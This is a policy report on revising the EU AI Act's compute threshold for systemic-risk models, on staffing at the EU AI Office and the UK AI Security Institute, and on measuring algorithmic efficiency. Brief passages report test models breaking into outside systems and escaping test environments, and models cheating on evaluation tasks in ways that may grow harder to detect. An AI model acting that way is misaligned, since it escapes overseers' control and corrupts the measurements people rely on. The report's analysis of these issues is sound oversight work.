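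The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission might use this power on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is well under the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* considered it highly likely that the Commission would look at designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek's, whatever its training compute.

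The scientific panel can start this process. As of 5 November 2026, the European Commission describes the panel as 60 independent experts appointed in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Most work in academia, and their combined expertise includes measuring compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must identify a contact at the developer and set out the facts and reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. The Commission can then choose whether to use its investigative powers.

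An alert always concerns a particular model, so the panel can't use one to change the threshold, but it can give advice. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes advising on the classification of systemic-risk models and helping to develop tools among the panel's tasks. These tasks would allow the panel to review an efficiency figure and publish its opinion. The Commission could ignore the opinion, though doing so publicly would be awkward.

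### The case for following the frontier upward

Erben and colleagues published the fullest treatment of how to revise the threshold in October 2025. They would raise it to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at various dates up to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide for planning an office's capacity, but even the lower figures would mean many assessments.

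After that first step, they expect regular increases in line with the four- to five-fold yearly growth in training compute. A regulator who reviews the threshold every six months would have to allow for compute to roughly double between reviews. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, two years of such growth would raise the threshold to between 1.6 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27. Over the same period, a downward index with a twofold cap would reduce the present 10^25 threshold to 2.5 × 10^24, which is 640 to 1,000 times lower, and no choice of efficiency estimate can reconcile the two policies.

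Erben and colleagues consider three ways to adjust the threshold. The first is to make it dynamic, for example by setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. A dynamic threshold makes planning harder for developers.

The tenfold gap also rests on an unstated assumption about efficiency. If training compute at the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer today can match the frontier of a year ago with about 1/13.5 of the compute now used at the frontier. A tenfold gap then corresponds to a lag of between ten and eleven months. If algorithms instead become 16 times as efficient each year, the lag is about six and a half months, and models that match the leaders of seven months ago can fall below the threshold. A regulator who wants to cover everything within a year of the frontier would therefore need an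 efficiency figure to set the gap, even with a threshold that rises every year.

The second method is a review at fixed intervals, with input from industry and technical experts. This allows time to examine the evidence, but developers may time their training runs around the reviews, and the field may change too much between them. The third is ongoing assessment by a dedicated regulatory body or expert panel, which can respond at any time. Doing this well requires considerable staff and good safeguards, and developers may face an unexpected assessment after a sudden change.

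In the study's executive summary, Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year, while in the main text they tentatively favour ongoing assessment by a dedicated body. The two are compatible, since such a body could publish its conclusions every six months and act between reviews only in an emergency. The study also suggests that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds so that developers can plan.

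They see a risk of strategic disclosure in all three methods. With a dynamic threshold, a leading company could announce a huge training run to raise the threshold and free its smaller models from the extra duties. It could also keep quiet about the run and leave its rivals subject to a low threshold. Under ongoing assessment, a company could reveal a capability it never intends to deploy in order to trigger a change that hurts a competitor. With a downward index, companies already above the threshold would lose little by publicising a striking efficiency gain, and the lower threshold that followed would burden smaller firms. Those firms would have good reason to keep their efficiency gains secret.

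Erben and colleagues accept that capabilities first seen at the frontier will become available with less compute. They would address this with other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it would bring in many old models. Their argument relies partly on training compute growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, though they note that the measurements are very uncertain. Compute is growing faster if efficiency improves 3× a year, but not if it improves 6× a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate.

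This damages their proposal less than it seems to, because they only want to identify the most advanced models. If all developers become more efficient at the same pace, however fast, the models trained with the most compute are still the most capable. Their method fails when some developers are much more efficient than others, because a very capable model can then fall below a threshold based on the biggest spenders. An index would certify the average efficiency gain, which isn't a good test of whether developers differ this much.

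### The case for lowering it

The argument for a lower threshold starts from the danger a model poses regardless of how it compares with others. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because twenty better models exist, yet the policy Erben and colleagues propose would stop covering it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP in the starting year and efficiency triples over the next year. A developer would then need about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to reproduce it, while the threshold may have risen from 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26. The model would have used less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

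Erben and colleagues can reply that society may adapt. That is plausible for software flaws, because companies can use better models to find and fix them. It is harder to see how quickly anyone could adapt to cheap help with biological weapons, and a regulator shouldn't assume that society has already adapted.

Designation lets the Commission regulate a model of any size, which supporters of a higher threshold can also cite, but it doesn't give the early warning that the threshold does. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, and Erben and colleagues suggest a first notice three to four weeks before training begins. A developer below the threshold has no automatic duty to announce a training run, so the Commission or the panel has to find out about the model some other way, quite possibly after its release, and then make a case for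 designating it. If anyone can download the model's parameters, a decision after release may come too late to matter.

DeepSeek strengthens this side of the argument because its models suggest that a developer can get close to the frontier with comparatively little compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the developments that undermine the compute test. But lowering the threshold would not obviously solve either problem. If further training that uses little compute can turn an ordinary model into a dangerous one, no compute threshold will reliably separate the two. LexisNexis discusses qualitative criteria as an alternative.

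The biggest objection to lowering the threshold is the extra work for the Commission. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A low threshold that triggered only a short notification would be much easier to defend, but Article 51 doesn't provide for one.

Erben and colleagues have the better argument about the threshold as the Act defines it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the office that enforces it can examine only a limited number of models. Their answer for models left below the threshold is much weaker, because it depends on the Commission noticing those models in time. An efficiency figure could help by showing which dangerous capabilities now take little enough compute for small developers to reproduce,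 and so where to look for models to designate.

### Where the revision stood in late 2026

The Commission has faced pressure both to raise and to lower the threshold since early 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He didn't say which development mattered more.

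Political pressure has mostly favoured a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reports that France and Germany wanted an increase to ease the burden on local firms. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls the threshold "too blunt" and also asks for an increase. Bertuzzi adds that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who now sits on the scientific panel, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains a form of rebuttal, so presumably they wanted one that was easier to use. In November 2025, CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) described the Act as a focal point in the wider debate about Europe's competitiveness.

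The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities. The note gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, as Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) also reports. The Commission can still use the existing criteria, but it was putting off work on them even though it would need them to designate dangerous models below a raised threshold.

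Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, even though experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were due to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Parliament and the Council could have changed the number themselves in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that simplifies parts of the AI Act, but they left both the number and the Commission's duty in Article 51 unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25.

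As of late 2026, there is no public sign of a delegated act on the threshold, a draft of one, or a formal panel opinion. The Commission's account of the panel's work mentions a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems, but it doesn't mention the threshold. An unpublished draft could still exist, and an act that Parliament and the Council were still examining would not appear in the consolidated text, which includes only changes already in force.

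## The EU AI Office's staff, workload and place inside the Commission

If the Commission wanted an official efficiency figure, it would most likely ask the AI Office to compile it. The office can already obtain much of the necessary data on training compute. But it has few people to spare, and nothing prevents the commissioners it serves from interfering with its figures.

### How many people it has

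The most detailed staff count comes from a Commission official who spoke to Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. At the end of July 2026, the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI Safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. These two units handle enforcement. Most of the other 73 people work in units that promote research, innovation and the use of AI in areas such as health.

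Other staff counts from the same week nearly match. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 staff across the two enforcement units. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports 36 in the safety unit, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian-language article relaying a Politico report, gives 37.

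The higher figure of "over 40" comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the whole office had more than 140 staff. She may have counted trainees or experts on loan, or a few people may have left by July. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave "more than 125" in May 2026, but this was probably out of date, because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had the same number in September 2025.

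The office has grown a lot since December 2024, when the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of them working on the AI Act. But it has grown more slowly than planned. In September 2025 it intended to hire another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Ten months later it was still 15 short of that total.

In summer 2026 the Commission proposed 38 more posts. These are almost certainly the "approximately 40" contract positions that Politis expects the two enforcement units to fill during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) says an expansion by 38 people is already under way, but according to Soares the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them were filled, the two units would have about 110 people.

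That is well below what the office's critics want. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) called for more than 200 staff in these two units by the end of 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In May 2026, Voss and four other MEPs wrote to the Commission that the office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

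All of them were referring to the office's existing duties, so running an index would require additional staff. A custodian team of fifteen, the rough guess given earlier, would be two-fifths the size of the current safety unit.

### Skills, pay and recruitment

Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suggests the unit has at least twenty technical people, though the Commission doesn't give the technical share for the office as a whole. Cybersecurity skills are useful for judging whether a model can break into computer systems, but an index would also need people who have trained language models and can check a developer's compute records. The office is closer to having the skills for the capability half of the index, because its official tasks already include developing benchmarks.

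The AI Office has hired some people with relevant experience. Transformer mentions Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. But the office has also lost staff, including Wout Schellaert, a former contractor on safety evaluations for OpenAI who joined in early 2025. Transformer found that at least two others moved to the UK institute in 2025.

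The Commission took a long time to fill senior posts in the AI Office. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole office, also managed the unit. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. tportal notes that he has no direct experience in AI safety. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in September 2025, nine months after applications closed. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since been appointed to it, and he would be a natural choice to take responsibility for the method behind an index.

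Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to improve an offer, and hiring takes several months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

The office can also hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Many Europeans with the right experience have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. For an index, the citizenship rule may matter more than pay. A specialist might accept a lower salary for a few years of interesting public work, but the office can't hire the many specialists who aren't EU citizens.

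The type of contract is also a problem. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. But the new posts are contract positions, which in Commission departments usually last six years at most. An index might have to run for decades, and someone has to remember why its method changed years earlier.

The Commission could contract out much of the research, as it did when its research service commissioned the study by Erben and colleagues. It would still need several staff who understood the work well enough to reject it. If a company challenged the figure in court, saying that a contractor had calculated it would be a poor defence.

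Money for experiments looks like a smaller problem than staff. Transformer cites a budget of €46.5 million, or about $55 million. The cheaper set of training experiments costed earlier, at around $1.6 million, would take 3% of that, and the $15 million set would take more than a quarter. The office also helps to set up the EU's AI factories, which are built around public supercomputers, so it may be able to get some computing time below commercial prices.

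### Whether its powers reach the data an index needs

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models under Article 91 of the AI Act and evaluate their models under Article 92. Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, including a model's withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. He gives a maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for those refusals as for other breaches.

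The legislature wrote these powers for supervising companies. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. A company could argue that it doesn't have to answer a yearly survey for an efficiency index, because the survey doesn't assess compliance.

The required documentation already contains much of what an index needs, which weakens that argument. Annex XI of the Act lists the number of parameters, information about the training data and the computational resources used in training, such as the number of FLOP. Providers must give the documentation to the AI Office on request, even if the office doesn't suspect them of anything. Article 53 also lets the Commission specify, by delegated act, how developers should measure and calculate their compute so that the figures are comparable.

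The Commission could also survey developers through the scientific panel. Article 91 lets the Commission request information that the panel needs for its tasks, if the request is proportionate. Those tasks include advising on how to classify models, so a panel that wanted to advise on the threshold could reasonably ask for compute data from many developers at once. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a court might reject this reading of the article, but it is probably the best legal basis for a survey.

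The office has already shown that it can question many companies at once. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Each was a "simple request for information", which the Commission distinguishes from a request by formal decision. Under the Act's parallel rules for AI systems, a company can decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Adding the same few compute questions to such a round every year would take the office little extra work.

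The resulting data would have gaps. Article 53 exempts openly released models below the systemic-risk threshold from the technical documentation requirement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model in MIRI's public forecast, is one of these. Its developer has published a good deal about how it was trained, but others may publish less, and one very efficient open model can set the trend for a whole capability level. The office may also have to wait for its baseline data, because WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, explains that providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

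The AI Office probably can't obtain developers' scaling experiments, potentially the best evidence, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The limits of that exemption came up in October 2026, when the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubt the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interprets the Act more broadly, as applying once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Even that interpretation wouldn't make the results of small training runs available for an index, because a run that never leaves the company's servers affects nobody outside the company.

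The Commission's power to evaluate models adds less than it appears to. The Commission can request access to a model through an API (a connection for other software), and even to its source code. The law firm Sorainen says it adopted detailed procedures for this on 20 July 2026. But it can evaluate a model only when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, which rules out routine yearly testing of every model. For models already on sale, it can pay for access like any other customer. Unreleased models are harder to access. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

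Confidentiality would make the index harder for outsiders to check. The Act protects trade secrets, so the office could use a company's compute figures but normally couldn't publish them. Even the published trend could reveal a single model's compute if the method follows record-holders, whereas an average over fifty models would reveal little.

The office's powers are enough to start an index using compliance data. To complete it, the office would need the legislature to extend the documentation duty to open models and make measuring efficiency an explicit purpose of the Article 91 power.

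### More supervision under the same name

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the office a much larger job. It makes the office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A typical example is a chatbot made by the model's developer. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the new role to 2 August 2026, the day the office's powers over models took effect.

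This brings the office steady casework. It must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to look into a system, and say whether it will act. It receives reports of serious incidents, can inspect business premises, and is responsible for pre-sale checks on some high-risk systems, which approved outside bodies will carry out. Since 2 December 2026 it has also helped to enforce a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, with draft guidelines open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

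Some of the workload comes later, because the Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The office can recover the cost of supervising AI systems from companies that break the rules, but it couldn't fund an index this way, because the cost of an index doesn't arise from any company's violation.

The 38 proposed posts are meant for these new enforcement tasks. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who estimates that only about 35 people work on enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible advice for a small regulator, but an index needs data on the smaller and more efficient models that such a regulator would ignore. An emergency, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, will also delay the figure if it happens in the week the figure is due.

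The AI Office has kept its name, unlike its British and American counterparts, and its mission has stayed broadly the same. Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* describes a body that would enforce the rules on general-purpose models and encourage the uptake of AI, and the office still does both. It has gained a sixth unit, for health and life science, and moved from writing guidance to enforcing the law. This continuity is an advantage for a custodian, but the office's mission has combined promotion with enforcement from the start.

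### Inside the Commission

The AI Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, a Commission department that reports to Virkkunen. The Commission created the office by decision in January 2024, and the legislature then wrote it into the AI Act. The Omnibus assigns powers to the office by name, but this gives it no independence because the Act treats the office as part of the Commission.

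The best argument for the arrangement is that one institution can measure, decide and act. Christoph compares it with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly and often slowly. The Commission moved faster under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, though none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the same office compiled the efficiency figure and drafted the new threshold, the drafters would at least have the evidence they need.

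A threshold decides which companies carry a costly burden, so it's also reasonable to want a politician to answer for that choice. MEPs can question Virkkunen about the office, as they did over its staffing. An independent agency could more easily present a debatable policy as a purely technical figure.

But accountability for the threshold doesn't require political control of the measurement. The AI Office also helps carry out plans to spread AI through European industry. A lower threshold would add duties for firms just behind the leaders, some of them European, and France and Germany have already asked for a higher one. An official who found that efficiency had risen sixfold would have to report it to superiors who have several reasons to prefer a smaller number, and who could delay the result by asking for another round of consultation.

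The Commission is under political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, Soares reports. *The New York Times* found that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical costs of acting alone, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. National governments also wanted to limit the office during the Omnibus negotiations. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft that gave the Commission less flexibility. A certified efficiency figure would be an obvious target for interference, although none of this shows that anyone has interfered with the office's technical findings.

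EU law bars commissioners from taking instructions from governments, which gives the office some protection against outside pressure. It doesn't protect the office's staff from the commissioners themselves, who appoint its managers and propose its budget. No rule requires the office to publish an efficiency figure by a fixed date or allows its scientists to release one over a commissioner's objection.

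A body can have that protection without leaving the Commission. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, is a Commission department, but EU law makes its director-general solely responsible for statistical methods and the content and timing of releases. The head of the AI Office has no comparable authority.

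## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could probably compile an efficiency figure sooner than the EU AI Office, because it has more specialists, more computing power and no enforcement cases to handle. But it can't compel anyone to hand over compute data, and the UK has no compute threshold that could be adjusted using the figure.

### From taskforce to security institute

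AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce was meant both to spread the use of large AI models in Britain and to make them safe. In September 2023 it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with more emphasis on the dangers of the most advanced models. Two months later, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

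Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the current name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. He had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed.

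Ministers presented this as continuity. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects, although the core work of testing models for dangerous abilities seems to have continued. In his letter, Kyle also kept open the possibility that models themselves could become a threat, not only the people misusing them.

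The new remit does not rule out an efficiency index. The instruction to test open models would help, since some of the most efficient models are open. But Kyle changed the remit with a speech and a letter, and a later minister could drop an index just as easily.

In summer 2026 the government closed AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved science into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On 30 November, AISI's website still listed the institute under the old department. An institute created by statute would have had its own legal existence, whatever happened to its department.

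### Staff, money and computing power

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it had more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. A New York Times article of May 2026, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reports roughly 100 employees in total. Even the lower figure is well above the 36 to 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit. A custodian team of fifteen, the rough guess used earlier, would take about a seventh of AISI's technical staff.

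Many of these people have worked at leading AI companies. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI can also hire from abroad, which the AI Office mostly can't. For example, an American who chose the institute over a job in San Francisco leads one of its red teams, which attack models to find their weaknesses. Most of AISI's published work is on testing finished models, so it might still have to recruit people for training experiments, but it already has staff who know how companies run such experiments.

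The institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The smaller set of training experiments costed earlier, at $1.6 million, would take less than 2% of that, and the larger set, at $15 million, about 17%. AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers in a programme worth over £1.5 billion. On 5,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, the smaller set would take about two weeks and the larger one about four months. Other researchers also want time on those machines, so AISI would have to schedule its experiments around theirs, but it is still better placed than most public bodies.

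The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 Budget included an additional £120 million for AISI. Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%. AISI already has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

AISI's leadership has been less stable than its funding. In June 2026 it still had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. By September Henry de Zoete was director. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that by the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer who helped build AISI's research programme, gave up that post at the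 end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair. An index can survive changes in leadership if the scientists who run it stay and keep good records, but this is a lot of change for a body that might have to defend one method for ten years.

### Access by agreement

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that it had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that people would use it to break into computer networks. The New York Times reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and that AISI's findings came out six days after the announcement.

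In September, Anthropic didn't give AISI its next version, Mythos 5.1. The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a US official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that De Zoete had already acknowledged the gap to a parliamentary committee, but said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

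The interruption was short. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all of them, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident about access but said a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

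Losing early access would harm an efficiency index less than it would harm safety testing. Many of the models that matter for catch-up progress are cheaper ones that follow the leading models. AISI can download the open ones without permission from the US government or anyone else. It can usually buy access to the others after release, although safeguards in the public versions may hide some of what the models can do.

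The compute data is a bigger problem. AISI says its partnerships give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches", which may include details of how they train their models. A company that shares such details in confidence hasn't thereby agreed to let a government publish a figure based on them, let alone one that could put its next model under new legal duties. AISI also can't compel a company to keep answering its questions.

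### What its trend figures measure

AISI's published trends are the nearest thing to an official index so far. They include estimates of the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, and it later reported that new models had exceeded both trends.

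Estimates of this kind usually follow a method developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Researchers first establish how long each task takes human experts. They have a model attempt the tasks, fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, typically 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. They then plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential trend:

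$$H_t = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

*H*₀ is the time horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time in months. If models can complete one-hour tasks at the start, then a year later they can complete tasks of about 2.8 hours if the doubling time is 8 months, or about 5.9 hours if it is 4.7 months.

The estimate can change quickly because only a few models a year set a new record, and two or three strong ones can noticeably steepen the trend line. Measurements also become less reliable when the best models can complete nearly all the test tasks. Someone then has to write longer tasks and find experts to time them.

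AISI's figures of 2.8× and 5.9× measure yearly growth in time horizons, not in algorithmic efficiency, so they can't go into the formula for an indexed threshold. By coincidence, they nearly match two of the efficiency estimates discussed earlier, 2.8× from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues and 6× from Ho, Denain and colleagues. A time horizon grows when developers use better algorithms, but also when they spend more on training or let a model work longer on each task. It could therefore double every few months with no improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

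Suppose a law had used AISI's figures to lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP over time, starting in November 2025. A developer planning a 2 × 10^24 FLOP run for November 2026 would first have expected a threshold of 3.5 × 10^24 and no extra duties. Three months later, the new estimate would have put the threshold at 1.7 × 10^24, below the planned run. The developer would have had nine months to adapt, which might be enough. The next update, "faster than both trends", is harder to deal with because it isn't a number. A custodian would have to certify a new figure or keep an old one that it no longer believed.

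Under the yearly cap of 2 suggested earlier, the threshold in November 2026 would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP whichever estimate was used, because both are above 2. AISI could have kept revising its estimate as the evidence came in.

AISI has also measured how far openly available models trail the best closed ones. It reports on its home page that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gives open and closed models the same tests, finds the earlier closed model that an open model matches, and counts the months between their releases. The results suggest that the gap is narrowing, but the evidence is not strong because it covers only two recent models and the ranges overlap.

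This is closer to what an index needs, because it holds capability fixed and follows it over time. Only the compute is missing. If a closed model took *C*₁ FLOP to train and an open model matches it *m* months later with *C*₂, the yearly efficiency gain is:

$$g = (C_1 / C_2)^{12/m}$$

If the open model used half as much compute, a lag of 7 months implies an efficiency gain of 3.3× a year, and a lag of 4 months implies 8×. If both models used the same amount, there was no gain, however short the lag. The lag therefore indicates how soon a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone, but efficiency can't be estimated from it without compute figures. It also covers only one field, and distillation may explain part of how the open model caught up.

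AISI doesn't appear to have published its own estimate of algorithmic efficiency. It doesn't list the topic among its examples of research areas, which include cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, and human control over AI systems. Its most closely related work studies how well AI systems can do AI research, which could help explain a future jump in efficiency but doesn't measure one.

A first attempt would require little that is new to AISI. AISI could apply MIRI's record-holder method to its own tests, using a capability level such as reliably completing one-hour cyber tasks. It would have to watch for cheating, where a model gets its result by breaking the task's rules. If a small model reached the capability level by cheating, training would look more efficient than it is. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes AISI research suggesting that cheating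 may become harder to detect as models improve.

AISI would also need good statisticians. The Royal Statistical Society told the AI minister in 2026 that the UK's regulatory framework had developed faster than the evaluation methods needed to support it. The society said statistical expertise is essential for communicating uncertainty, among other things. AISI should probably take that advice, since its headline figure nearly halved in three months.

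### The international network

AISI could share some of the measurement with other countries. Canada, Japan, Singapore and other countries now have similar institutes, and several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes' names have, and lists measurement first.

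A network for measurement would be a sensible place to agree on what counts as the same capability and which computation to include. Members could run the same tests separately and compare results, which would expose errors and make it harder for one government to distort the figure. Australia's new institute, for instance, plans to exchange staff with AISI and conduct joint research on measuring and testing risks. But the network can't oblige a company to disclose anything, and its members could be slow to agree.

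Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AISI to have a larger international role. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. His administration might accept a common way to measure efficiency more readily than a common rule, as long as the measure carried no duties.

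### The promised law

AISI is a directorate, a division of a ministry. No act of Parliament gives it duties or lets it demand information from a company. A law to change this has been more or less on the government's agenda since 2024.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, Kyle said a consultation would follow shortly. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* records that the government later went further in its reply to a Commons committee, committing to putting the institute on a statutory footing.

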